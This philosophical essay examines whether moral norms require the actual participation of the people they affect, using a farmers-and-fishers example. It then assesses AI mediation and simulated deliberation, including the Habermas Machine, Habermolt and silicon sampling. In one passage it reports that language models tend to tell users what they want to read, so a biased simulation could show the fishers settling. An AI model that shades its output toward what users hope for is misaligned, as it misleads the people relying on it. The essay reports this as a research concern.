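4. Therefore nobody has justified a norm to people who have had no chance to answer.

Rainer Forst bases his moral theory on a right to justification. The reasons that people give one another must be *reciprocal*, so that nobody claims what he denies to others or assumes that they share his values, and *general*, so that nobody affected is left out. Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, reaches a related view in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) by considering a man standing on someone's foot. The victim could tell him that pain is bad, which is a reason for anyone to want the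 foot free. Or she could demand that he get off, which gives him a reason addressed to him and presupposes that she has the authority to make demands of him. McCarthy finds a similar idea in Habermas, whose theory expresses equal respect through each participant's right to accept or reject the reasons that others offer.

In this constitutive argument, giving the fisher a chance to answer is part of justifying the rule *to her*, so the farmers owe her that chance even when they already know what she will say. It is less clear what her answer helps to constitute. The man ought to have got off the foot before its owner complained. Forst thinks that when people cannot agree, we can still use reciprocity and generality to tell which of their claims others could reasonably reject. Both philosophers therefore allow for moral judgments that come before any actual exchange.

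### People make the norms that bind them

1. A norm binds free people only if they impose it on themselves.
2. People impose a norm on themselves only if they have a hand in making it.
3. Therefore a norm does not bind people who had no hand in making it.

Habermas says that participants see themselves as having written the norms they have to obey. This argument is also constitutive, and it is the most demanding of the four. As it stands, it proves too much, because it implies that a farmer who stayed home during the meeting could drain the river with a clear conscience, as could anyone who moved to the valley the following year. Kant also thought that each person imposes the moral law on herself, but he thought she does so by her own reason, without needing others to take part.

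A milder version would require only that people can question a norm and help to change it. The newcomer could then help decide whether to keep the minimum flow, though she had no part in adopting it. This version is more plausible, but it allows a norm to bind her before she has said anything about it.

### Rawls, Goodin, Wellmer and Kitcher

Several philosophers think that people can reason well about what others would accept without bringing them together. Habermas complained that Rawls designs "the basic norms of a well-ordered society on the drafting table" and so takes over a task that belongs to citizens. When the two debated their theories in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1995, Rawls answered that the original position is a tool for citizens to use. Citizens discuss in public whether it captures what they believe about fairness, and whether they can accept its principles on reflection.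 Rawls called this discussion an "omnilogue" because it includes everyone, and said that a philosopher has no more authority in it than anybody else. He added that Habermas's procedure relies on substantive moral ideas, since we judge procedures partly by whether their results are just.

Rawls lets one person apply his test, but all citizens have to discuss whether it is a good one. This answers the charge that the philosopher decides everything. It gives the fishers less say than Habermas would, because once the public had adopted the test, a single official could apply it to the river without consulting them.

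Goodin thinks much of the conversation can take place inside people's heads. If each of the valley's 520 residents spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would last almost 87 hours, and no nation could hold a meeting in which everyone spoke that long. *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2003), a chapter of his book *Reflective Democracy*, distinguishes the external side of deliberation, in which people exchange reasons, from the internal side, in which each person weighs them. Even at a meeting, each person has to do the weighing in their own head. Goodin suggests that people imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about and ask what those others would say about a proposal.

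This method can include more people than any meeting could, even those who can never speak. Goodin would support it with better access to education, art and literature. He has some evidence that internal deliberation matters. In *When Does Deliberation Begin*, he and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they took in information than during the formal discussion.

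Klosko (2005), in *Democracy and Liberty*, thinks Goodin's case is strong enough to be a problem for anyone who believes in deliberation. If talking to others only broadens our outlook, we can broaden it in other ways, and people who strongly disagree may quarrel when they meet. Klosko thinks this leaves little more than advice to think before voting.

This underrates what a real opponent does. A farmer who imagines a fisher hears only the objections that he can think of, and he decides when she has run out of them. A real fisher might ask whether he has read the hydrological survey, which the imagined one won't mention unless he already has it in mind. He also depends on what real fishers have said or written before. Goodin can accept all this. *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* quotes him as saying that the more democratic our internal reflections become, the less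 it matters that collective procedures fall short, which allows that it may still matter. But these points all concern how reliable imagination is. They support real participation as a source of evidence, and they wouldn't apply to a person with a good enough imagination.

The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer doubts that agreement could make a norm right even if everybody took part. In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), he argues that each person who joins a rational consensus accepts its conclusion because of the reasons for it, and that the others' acceptance is not a further reason. Suppose a fisher has convinced one farmer that the diversion would ruin her for very little gain. The farmer's conclusion does not become more correct when the last of his neighbours agrees, although he may feel surer that he has overlooked nothing. This objection is hard to answer, except where the reasons favour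 several norms equally.

Kitcher's concession about individuals raises a different problem. He advises individuals to model their deliberation on the group's conversation, which makes sense only if there is some fact about how a conversation would go even when nobody will hold it. Suppose a farmer notices that his sluice is draining the pool where a fisher keeps her catch. He imagines what she and the neighbours would say, and closes the sluice. He has done the right thing, and he did not need to ask because there was no time. A rule for the whole valley has higher stakes, and the residents have time to consult one another. Those are excellent prudential reasons for asking, but they do not show that the correctness of a rule depends on an actual conversation when the correctness of an act does not.

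Lane says in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* that people almost always learn of a moral problem from somebody else. If that is right, Kitcher's advice also has a limit. The farmer can imagine the conversation only once he knows there is something to discuss, so a fisher may have to complain before he can reason well without her.

Habermas has less room to reject a conversation imagined by one person than his tone suggests, because he lets participants speak for those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an extreme case, in which the actual participants might be only two people while the affected parties include everyone alive and everyone yet to be born. Two people who imagine what billions would say have very little advantage over one person who does the same.

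### Does hypothetical consent count?

Suppose a fisher complains that the farmers knew what she would say but never asked her. Better prediction would not satisfy her, because she is claiming a right to an answer, or a share in making the norms that bind her. Whether her complaint is a good one depends on what hypothetical consent can justify.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not justify forcing him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

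Dworkin thought that hypothetical agreement has another use. In his example, two people playing cards discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can tell him that he would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed it before the game. She means that this solution is so obviously fair that only someone with a winning hand would object, not that he has to keep an agreement he never made.

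A farmer may use the fishers' hypothetical acceptance of a six-unit guarantee in the same way. He cannot hold them to it like a promise, but he can cite it to show that the guarantee is fair. Dworkin's argument therefore refutes the claim that the fishers have bound themselves because they would have agreed. It does not refute (U), which concerns what people could accept and does not imply that they have promised anything.

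The philosopher David Enoch defends a larger role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the last word on a decision, and only actual consent respects it. *Non-alienation* is living in keeping with one's own deepest commitments, and hypothetical consent can matter to it. Suppose a patient is unconscious, and her doctors know that her faith would lead her to refuse a blood transfusion. This gives them some reason not to give her one, even though she hasn't actually refused. If she were awake, they would have to ask her, however sure they were of her answer.

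Enoch's distinction weakens the argument from authorship. If a fisher would accept a norm because of what she cares about, the norm is not alien to her, whether or not she helped to write it. She may still want to be an author in the fuller sense of having had some control, but that is a wish for sovereignty, and we then need to know what she is sovereign over. She has the last word on whether to sell her boat, but nobody has the last word on whether the farmers may ruin the other fishers.

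The fisher is awake and lives a mile from the hall, so the farmers wrong her if they impose a rule on her without hearing her. Treating her this way would wrong her even if the rule were perfectly fair, just as a court would wrong a guilty man by convicting him without a trial.

Ernst Tugendhat, whom Habermas discusses in the 1983 essay, came close to this conclusion. He held that a person can in principle work out alone whether a norm is equally good for everyone, but that the people concerned must still reach an agreement themselves, because morality requires respect for their wills. Habermas replied that this turns discourse into a way of balancing power and no longer distinguishes a valid norm from one that people happen to accept. This objection holds if their agreement is supposed to make the norm valid, but not if the norm is valid because it is equally good for all and their agreement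 is a condition of imposing it.

A defender of participation may object that the correctness of a moral norm cannot be neatly separated from its imposition, because morality has no council or police. People impose moral norms by making demands and blaming those who ignore them. On Darwall's account, calling an act morally wrong already implies something about what others may demand. But people may have the standing to make a demand without having made it, as the owner of the foot did. The norm is then correct if they could justify the demand, so actual participation is again not required.

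Participation can change the situation that a norm has to fit. Suppose the farmers have ignored the fishers for a generation. If they now set a six-unit guarantee without meeting the fishers, they continue this treatment, but giving them a proper hearing first would help to end it. The fishers might reasonably accept the guarantee only if it comes with a hearing. The hearing is then part of what makes the arrangement right, though it does not affect how much water the fish need.

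### Deferring to a small group

Lafont's work on democracy explains why people may object to a good decision they had no part in. *Democracy for Us, Citizens* (2021), the introduction to her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, starts from research by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Martin Gilens, who found that most US citizens have remarkably little influence on policy. Policies sometimes match what most citizens want, but only when the oligarchs want the same thing. If the valley's farmers alone ran the council and their rules happened to suit the fishers, the fishers would be no closer to governing themselves.

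In the book, Lafont uses this ideal of self-government to argue against letting citizens' assemblies make binding decisions. Supporters say that an assembly decides as the whole public would if everyone had the same time and information. Lafont replies that everybody else would have to defer to it blindly, because they did not choose its members, cannot dismiss them, and have not been through the discussion that changed the members' minds. The members also usually disagree, so a citizen who hears that 60 of 99 voted for a measure cannot tell whether she would have been among the 60 or the 39. Lafont would rather have assemblies supply arguments to the wider public, so that citizens can persuade one another.

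But not all deference is blind. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin describes cases in which people do something only partly because others tell them to. He suggests that autonomy may come in degrees, even if any deference makes a person less than fully autonomous. A fisher who follows an assembly's advice because its report answers most of her own objections has given up much less autonomy than one who follows it without having seen the report. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* takes up a related point from Buchanan, who thinks that excessive deference, such as women's deference to men in patriarchal societies, is morally and prudentially dangerous. But since everyone depends on others for most of what they know, he would improve the institutions people rely on instead of trying to make each person self-sufficient.

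Lafont's objection is still serious when an assembly's decision binds people. If the valley chose 26 residents by lot, she could deny that they had any right to rule the other 494. But that would not show that their conclusion about the river was wrong, and an outsider who read their report might have every reason to believe it.

### The wise judge

Suppose a retired judge has lived in the valley for 40 years and owns neither land nor a boat. She correctly foresees everything the fishers would say about any proposal for the river, including how they would answer the farmers' replies. Without calling a meeting, she declares that the original diversion rule is morally wrong.

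She is right, and she did not judge too soon, because the farmers have no reason for the rule that the fishers could accept, and they had none before anyone spoke. On the plainest reading of Habermas, she would have had to wait for the fishers' own answers. The word "could" in (D) gives the better result because it lets her judge without them.

The valley may still need the fishers to take part, even if the judge can foresee their answers. She presumably learned to do so by listening to them for 40 years. Others can check her forecasts only by asking the fishers or by looking at how often she has been right before. If a farmer claimed the same ability, his neighbours would have good reason to doubt him.

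She has more difficulty choosing between six units and seven. If the fishers would form their preferences only by talking, she has nothing yet to foresee. Even if she can make a forecast, announcing it may make it false. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, Apel argues that nobody can predict how people will react once they know of predictions about their own behaviour. Marx predicted that workers would sink into misery. Partly because of such predictions, workers formed unions and governments brought in reforms, and the misery did not arrive as he had predicted. Apel thinks the real alternative to planning people's lives from above is to keep consulting them and seeking their agreement.

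He overstates the difficulty. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can sometimes make one that still comes true. Suppose the fishers would settle for six units if nobody made a forecast. If the judge announces that they will settle for *x* units, they take offence or grow more hopeful, and settle for 3.5 + *x*/2. If she announces six, they hold out for 6.5. If she announces seven, they settle for seven. Her forecast then comes true, but without it they would have settled for six.

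In other cases, any forecast the judge announces will be false. A stubborn fisher might refuse a guarantee if the judge says she will accept it, and accept it if the judge says she will refuse. The judge can still foresee the fisher's choice if the forecast is kept secret, but then the judge cannot use it to justify the guarantee to her.

Suppose the judge does keep quiet and the council adopts a guarantee of six units on her private advice. A fisher may think six units fair and still object that the judge and the council never asked her. They can meet most of this complaint by publishing their reasons, listening to the replies and changing the rule if somebody raises an objection they cannot answer. If the judge is as good as she believes, this will take the council a few evenings.

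Suppose the judge predicted that a fisher would agree, but the fisher refuses. The judge was predicting what the fisher would say in a good conversation, so a refusal out of fear or anger does not refute the prediction. But the judge has to find out whether that is why the fisher refused. She cannot treat her prediction as the fisher's real answer, because the refusal may be the first sign that the prediction was wrong.

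## How well can AI systems simulate what people would say?

The retired judge could foresee what the fishers would say only after 40 years of listening. A council with less time might instead use a *large language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which can write plausible speech for almost anyone.

People use language models in deliberation in three ways. A model can mediate by drafting something that participants might all accept, based on the views they state. It can predict how a particular person or group would answer a question. Or it can write a *simulated conversation*, in which an AI system produces the contributions of people who do not take part. Participants can object if a mediator misunderstands them, but people misrepresented in a simulated conversation may never find out.

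### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, built a mediator and named it the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. If five people from the valley used the system to discuss the river, they would go through these steps:

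1. Each person takes five minutes to write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible *group statements*, each of which tries to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show.
4. The five people rank those statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
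5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the people rank these too.
6. Each person chooses between the best original statement and the best revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election counts whole rankings so that similar drafts do not split the vote. Suppose two drafts propose a guarantee of six units in slightly different words, and a third proposes seven. If people could only name their favourite, supporters of six units might split between the first two drafts and let the third win. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

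### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write the group's statements. These mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Outside readers found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The system therefore had a modest advantage over amateurs with some training, but this result does not show how it would compare with a professional mediator.

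The revisions had a larger effect. In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether they did so only because they had put more work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. People ranked that version's statements higher, so their criticisms had improved the result.

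Members' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views more than proportional weight. Habermas and Kitcher would probably welcome this, since the people most likely to refuse a norm are often few.

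The system ran on Chinchilla, a language model that its designers now call small and dated. Newer models may well write better statements. But people can prefer one statement to another without accepting it as a norm. A fisher, for example, may prefer one of two statements about the river and still reject both. Farmers and fishers might also all endorse the sentence "The river should serve everyone who depends on it" and remain one unit apart. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but they warn that a system used to seek endorsement from much larger groups might produce short, bland ones.

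### Agreement without exchange

The people in the machine's groups did not talk to one another. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that this is not deliberation. He thinks people learn what others value partly through the friction of disagreeing with them in person. He also points out that the experiments measured whether people agreed more about the issue, but not whether they came to respect or trust one another. The organisers of the Dallas weekend did ask participants how they felt about their opponents, and found that those feelings had become warmer.

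Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants act only four times, writing twice and evaluating statements twice, always alone. They never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. In his view, the system adds up the preferences people arrive with, whereas deliberation should let them reconsider what they want. He also objects that the design is based on the assumption that every discussion should end in agreement, so it leaves no room for people to discover that two positions are irreconcilable.

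Palomo Hernández thinks the machine's name rests on a misunderstanding. Its designers take Habermas to believe that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas requires only that participants be open to agreement, and even calls consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article on the public sphere. But that article is about politics, where Habermas accepts majority decisions and compromise. His moral test is still whether everyone could agree, so the designers are closer to his moral theory than Palomo Hernández suggests.

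Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI could help people deliberate, but raises doubts about what kind of agreement a consensus-generating system would produce and whom it would include. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with "communicative autonomy", roughly people's freedom to work out their views through discussion.

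In the river case, the conflict might be that a farmer who wants a fisher's agreement has to find a reason she can accept, while the Habermas Machine looks for a statement that both will rank highly. The machine can sometimes find one by leaving out what they disagree about, so the two may endorse the same statement for reasons that neither has told the other.

In their reply to Sætra, Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, but regard it as an open question whether a good proposal needs either. Privacy also has advantages. People may write what they would not say in front of their neighbours, and participants in the experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. A fisher who owes a farmer money would have reason to prefer writing in private to speaking at a public meeting.

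They also argue that critics should consider the people a small meeting leaves out. A thousand residents could divide into 100 groups of ten, and the system could look for common ground within each group, then among groups, and finally among clusters of groups. Nobody has shown that this works at that scale. The system would propose statements that people could reject, and a statement could record a group's agreement on one point and disagreement on another.

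This last suggestion answers part of Palomo Hernández's complaint, because a mediator that can report disagreement does not have to manufacture consensus. It does not answer the complaint that participants never exchange reasons. If a fisher writes that the diversion would ruin her, a farmer learns this only if the model includes it in the group statement, and even then he does not have to reply. This is a fault in how the researchers organised the discussion, and they could correct it by letting participants answer one another between rounds.

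### Predicting one person's answer

The Habermas Machine already has to predict which drafts individuals would prefer, because it holds a simulated election before anyone has seen them. DeepMind's researchers trained the predicting model on rankings by earlier participants, and it did better than a large language model that was state of the art at the time but had no such training. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily predict people's preferences better.

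Tessler and colleagues doubt that any model will predict participants' preferences perfectly. They worry more about errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. Language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English or another language, or who find it hard to put their views into words. If the seasonal workers come from abroad, the model's predictions might be wrong more often for them than for the farmers. The average error across all 520 residents would barely reflect this, because the workers make up less than 4% of the valley.

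The Habermas Machine starts from an opinion the person has written on the question, but a simulated respondent may have to answer without one. The simplest way to build such a respondent is to give a language model a demographic profile, such as that of a 34-year-old woman who picks fruit in the valley each summer and cannot vote there, and ask it to answer as she would. Argyle and colleagues, who introduced this method in 2023, call it *silicon sampling*. It may be useful for estimating how a group would answer. But two workers with the same profile can still disagree about the river, and the profile does not show which of them would refuse.

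An interview gives the model more information about a person. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for the people who sign up. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of what it learns. It can then join discussions while the user is away, write an opinion in her name, propose group statements and rank other agents' statements. If she asks it to join a particular discussion, it interviews her about that topic first.

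When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, which had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. The researchers compared opinions from the same discussion using a standard measure of text similarity, on which higher numbers mean more similar texts.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **From its general record of the user** | 766 | 0.745 |
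| **From a record kept by an agent running outside the site** | 107 | 0.747 |
| **After an interview on the topic** | 33 | 0.649 |

Opinions were more varied when the agent had asked its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without asking began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had a substantial record of their users. Longer records were associated with slightly more similar opinions. Agents outside the site could run on different language models, but their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that when a model lacks a person's view on a topic, it writes what language models generally write about it.

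The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who gave those interviews may have had more distinctive views to begin with. People who really agree will also express similar opinions, so similar opinions aren't necessarily errors. Low and colleagues call diversity an imperfect proxy for faithful representation. To measure accuracy directly, they would have to ask users the same questions without showing them the agents' answers, and compare the two sets of answers.

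But the pattern is worrying for a test that depends on what each person would accept. A model *flattens* a group when it makes the members sound more alike than they are. Suppose 19 seasonal workers would accept compensation for lost work, and the twentieth would refuse it because she wants to keep coming to the valley. A model that writes what such workers typically want will predict that all 20 would accept. It would describe the group well but omit the one objection that the others need to hear.

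The website lets users edit or withdraw anything their agents have written, and emails each user weekly about an action that may have misrepresented her. This safeguard is sensible but works only for people who read the email. The site updates its group statement without waiting for users. When an agent proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until that participant or her agent moves it. The statement the site currently presents as the group's consensus may therefore depend partly on rankings that no person or agent has made.

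### What counts as representing someone?

Low and colleagues also describe a study by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to stand in for people in a group seeking consensus. Jarrett and colleagues say an agent represents a person well if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with the person present. They report that current models can approximate this.

The definition makes sense if people care mainly about the decision, but an agent can meet it easily when the person it represents has little influence. Suppose the valley votes on the original diversion rule and the farmers win by 400 to 120. If an agent wrongly recorded one fisher as a supporter of the rule, the farmers would still win, by 401 to 119, so by this definition the agent would have represented her perfectly. If the rule needed everyone's acceptance, the same mistake could remove the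 only objection to it.

An agent may also predict a person's present answer correctly but fail to predict what she would accept after a good conversation. To predict a fisher's considered answer, a model would have to simulate both her and the people who would change her mind.

### Simulating the whole conversation

Low and colleagues trace such simulations to a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who filled a virtual town with characters run by a language model and watched them interact. The characters did not represent real people, so they could behave plausibly without matching how any actual person would behave.

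In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose simulating public deliberation and show how to do it with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that newer ones have surpassed. They ask it to invent ten people with different stakes in an issue, then to check whether it has left out an important perspective. They give it background information and have it divide the ten people into groups. The simulated groups discuss which values are at stake, suggest policies and list the advantages and drawbacks of each. Finally, the model ranks the policies as each invented person would.

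In Rountree and Gastil's example, about mental health in American schools, the invented participants include a pupil who wants counsellors who understand pupils' cultures and experiences, a teacher who worries about who will see the records, and a head teacher who points out that some pupils have good reasons not to involve their parents. These points are relevant, and a school board might have missed some of them. Rountree and Gastil admit that real conversations are much less tidy.

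Rountree and Gastil suggest several uses for simulated discussions. A trainee facilitator could practise by interrupting one and seeing how it continues. In a new pandemic, a health official could use a simulation to draft a list of likely disputes about quarantine and travel, then put it to the communities concerned within three days. A class of students from similar backgrounds could respond to simulated people from different ones. But Rountree and Gastil would mix real and simulated participants only when little is at stake, and never as a way to avoid inviting marginalised people. They want simulations to support human judgment. Drawing on Lafont, they reject replacing it entirely because the public would then have to defer blindly to a computer program.

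In *The Synthetic Public*, Feofanov (2026) is more hostile to simulation and treats it and deliberation as opposing political tendencies. His concern is serious if a government uses invented citizens to claim public support. It is much weaker when a trainee practises with invented people, or when an official shows a simulated discussion to real communities and asks what it got wrong.

A simulated transcript can be plausible even if real people would have reached a different conclusion. Rountree and Gastil leave most of the testing to future research, but they suggest some comparisons researchers could make. Real participants often become less polarised when they hear a range of views, and simulated participants should do so under the same conditions. The simulated participants' opinions should also change as they learn more about the policy. Irrelevant details, such as how emotionally someone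 tells a story, should not alter the simulated group's factual judgments.

A stricter test would have a model simulate one real meeting. Researchers could give it the briefing material and the Dallas participants' opinions from before the weekend, and have it simulate the discussions. It would have to predict how far each party's views on refugees would shift and which people would change their minds. But models may have learned these published results in training, and could then repeat them without simulating the discussions well. A better test would be to record the model's predictions before a new assembly meets and compare them with what its members decide.

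Even a simulation that passed would have a further weakness, because the same model writes both the farmer's arguments and the fisher's replies. The model was trained on far more writing about fishing and farming than any resident of the valley has read, so it may produce objections that a farmer thinking alone would miss. But if it wrongly predicts that fishers will always move for enough money, every simulated fisher may reflect the mistake and no simulated farmer will correct it. As Rountree and Gastil warn, language models also tend to produce what their users want to read, so a council that hopes the fishers will settle may get a simulation in which they do.

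### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose all 20 seasonal workers would accept a rule after a good conversation, and a simulation predicts each worker's answer with 95% accuracy (a hypothetical figure). If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 answers right is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, it wrongly predicts that at least one worker would refuse.

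To have a 95% chance of correctly reporting that the workers are unanimous, the simulation would need to be about 99.7% accurate for each worker. For all 520 residents, it would need to be about 99.99% accurate for each person. Running it several times helps if its mistakes are random. Taking the majority answer from three independent runs for each worker raises the chance of correctly reporting unanimity from 36% to about 86%. But if the model is wrong about a worker because it lacks some fact about her life, it will probably make the same mistake each time.

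The errors so far have been cautious, because a false report of refusal would lead the council to go back and ask the workers. A false report of unanimity is more dangerous, and how likely it is depends on the kind of error the simulation makes. The table compares this simulation with one that gives every worker the majority's answer.

| What the workers would really say | How the simulation errs | Accuracy per worker | Chance that it reports unanimous acceptance |
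|---|---|---|---|
| **All 20 accept** | Independently | 95% | 36% |
| **19 accept, 1 refuses** | Independently | 95% | 2% |
| **19 accept, 1 refuses** | Gives everyone the majority's answer | 95% | 100% |

The last two simulations are equally accurate, each getting 19 of 20 workers right on average. But the one with independent errors usually shows the refusal, while the one that gives every worker the majority's answer never does. This difference wouldn't matter if the valley were taking a majority vote, because the rule would pass whether 19 or all 20 workers accepted it.

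A simulation can get the group's total right and still mislead the council. Suppose it correctly predicts 19 acceptances and one refusal, but attributes the refusal to the wrong worker. That would be accurate enough for a poll. But the council might then offer that worker a winter wage she does not need, while the worker who would really refuse, because her daughter is at school in the valley, hears that everyone's objections have been met.

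## Would an accurate AI simulation meet the standard?

Suppose the valley's simulation makes none of these mistakes. It correctly predicts what each of the 520 residents would say about the river, including their replies to one another, and it ends with all of them accepting a guaranteed minimum flow of six units.

To meet Habermas's or Kitcher's standard, a simulation would have to predict what people would accept in an ideal conversation, not just what would happen at the meeting the valley would really hold. A fisher who owes a farmer money might keep quiet at the real meeting, and an accurate simulation of that meeting would show her keeping quiet. In an ideal conversation, she would have no reason to fear the farmer. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that the simulation also correctly predicts what she would accept there.

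### The four positions again

A utilitarian who treats the participants' verdict only as evidence of what is right, and doesn't require them to give it in person, can use the simulation just as he would use a conversation. But even a perfect prediction of what people would accept is no better a guide to what is right than their actual acceptance.

An accurate simulation is a bigger problem for the realist who insists that only the affected people can supply the evidence. She would be mistaken, because the council would have the fishers' evidence without consulting them. Her best reply is that a simulation could be accurate without anyone having good reason to believe it is.

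Rawls held that agreement makes principles right and that one person can work out what the agreement would be. Someone who accepts both claims can accept the simulation in principle. But Rawls designed his veil of ignorance to produce one result, while the valley's conversation may have several. If the council runs the simulation 100 times, varying who speaks first, and 60 runs end with six units and 40 with seven, neither figure is the single verdict. The runs are more useful for eliminating options. If the original diversion rule wins acceptance in none of them, and they are a fair sample of the possible ideal conversations, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such conversations would accept it. That is useful evidence for anyone who considers a rule wrong when no ideal conversation would accept it, although no number of runs could show that the share is exactly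 zero.

On the plainest reading of Habermas, even an accurate simulation would not meet the standard. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) quotes a passage in which Habermas says that his theory "stands or falls" with two assumptions, one of which is that people can justify norms only in a real discourse. A hypothetical discourse inside a computer is no more real than one inside a person's head. Similarly, a pollster who correctly predicts every vote has not elected anyone. A follower of Habermas can avoid this conclusion by relying on the word "could" in (D), but then gives up the claim that a norm's correctness depends on actual participation.

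### Which arguments for participation survive?

An accurate simulation would represent people's interests as well as they know them, so the argument that people know their own interests best would not count against it. The same is true of the argument that interests change in conversation, provided that the simulation includes those changes. However, if nothing yet determines whether a fisher would prefer a steady catch or an uneven one, an accurate simulation can only show that she might choose either, and she still has to choose.

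The simulation's accuracy does not affect the other two arguments. A fisher who demanded an answer from the farmers has not received one if they have answered only a model of her. The council could give her the transcript so that she would know their reasons, but she could question those reasons only if somebody was prepared to reply. She also had no part in making the rule, because the model's acceptance is not something she did, however closely it matches what she would have done.

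As with the wise judge, these complaints may be about the right to impose a rule, not whether the rule is correct. If so, the council could learn from an accurate simulation which rule is correct, but that would not entitle it to impose the rule on people it had never heard.

### How would anyone know that it was accurate?

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach as "validate-then-simulate". Researchers compare a model's answers with those of real people, and if the two are close enough, they treat the model as interchangeable with people in further studies. This is reasonable if the new questions resemble the old ones.

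A moral question may not resemble any that the simulation has already predicted correctly. Suppose a company offers to buy the river's whole summer flow and support every resident for life. The residents have never faced such a choice, so a model that correctly predicted their quarrels over nets may still be wrong about this. The council can check only by asking them. If the simulation is wrong about one of the 520 residents, the council has less than a 10% chance of finding her by questioning 50 at random. To have a 95% chance, it would have to question 494.

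Separate interviews would also show only what people think now. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) started each simulated participant with the answer that a real person had given before a group discussion of a logic puzzle. In the fairest comparisons, the simulated groups still reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. The simulation started with the right opinions but went wrong during the discussion, and Shao could discover this only because there were real discussions to compare it with.

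*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that affected communities may notice failures that technical reviewers miss. It proposes that these communities help choose the scenarios and assumptions, that any conflict between the simulation and what they report be treated as a failure of the model, and that they be able to contest the results before anyone bases a policy on them. These conditions would make a simulation more trustworthy, but they would also require much of the conversation that the simulation was supposed to replace.

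A defender of simulation can fairly reply that people rely on instruments in cases they have not checked. If a model had correctly predicted the results of 50 citizens' assemblies on 50 unfamiliar questions, the valley would have some reason to trust it on the next. But some moral questions are new because one side has hardly been able to speak. A model trained on everything in print when John Woolman was young would have had far more material by slaveholders than by slaves.

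### Who controls the simulation?

Before the simulation starts, somebody has to decide whom it includes, what they know, how sympathetic they are and when the conversation ends. The valley's residents alone might settle on six units, but if the council added the families on the estuary, the group might settle on eight. Both results could be accurate predictions of different conversations, so the council cannot use accuracy to decide which conversation to hold.

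The council could also run the simulation repeatedly and publish only the result it liked. If a rule has a 10% chance of unanimous acceptance in any one run, the chance of at least one unanimous acceptance in 20 independent runs is about 88%. To guard against this, the council could publish every run and all the instructions it gave.

The developers of the model have some control too. Monti points out that if they forbid certain words, the model can't use those words or contest the ban. A seasonal worker whom the farmers cheated might have to speak very rudely to describe what happened. If the developers trained the model to stay polite, the simulated worker may sound much less wronged than the real one is.

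Real meetings also have organisers who choose the agenda and the experts. But participants can rebel, as some members of the French climate convention did when they interrupted the discussion of the carbon tax. If the model is good enough, a simulated participant can object to the agenda too, but the council can delete the objection and restart the simulation.

### Does it matter that a language model cannot mean what it says?

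Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, argues that a language model can write sentences that appear to make Habermas's three validity claims, to truth, rightness and sincerity, but cannot vouch for those claims. It has no experience of the world to check its writing against, no place among equals in a society, and no inner states to be sincere about. Monti attributes whatever competence it has to the people whose texts its developers used.

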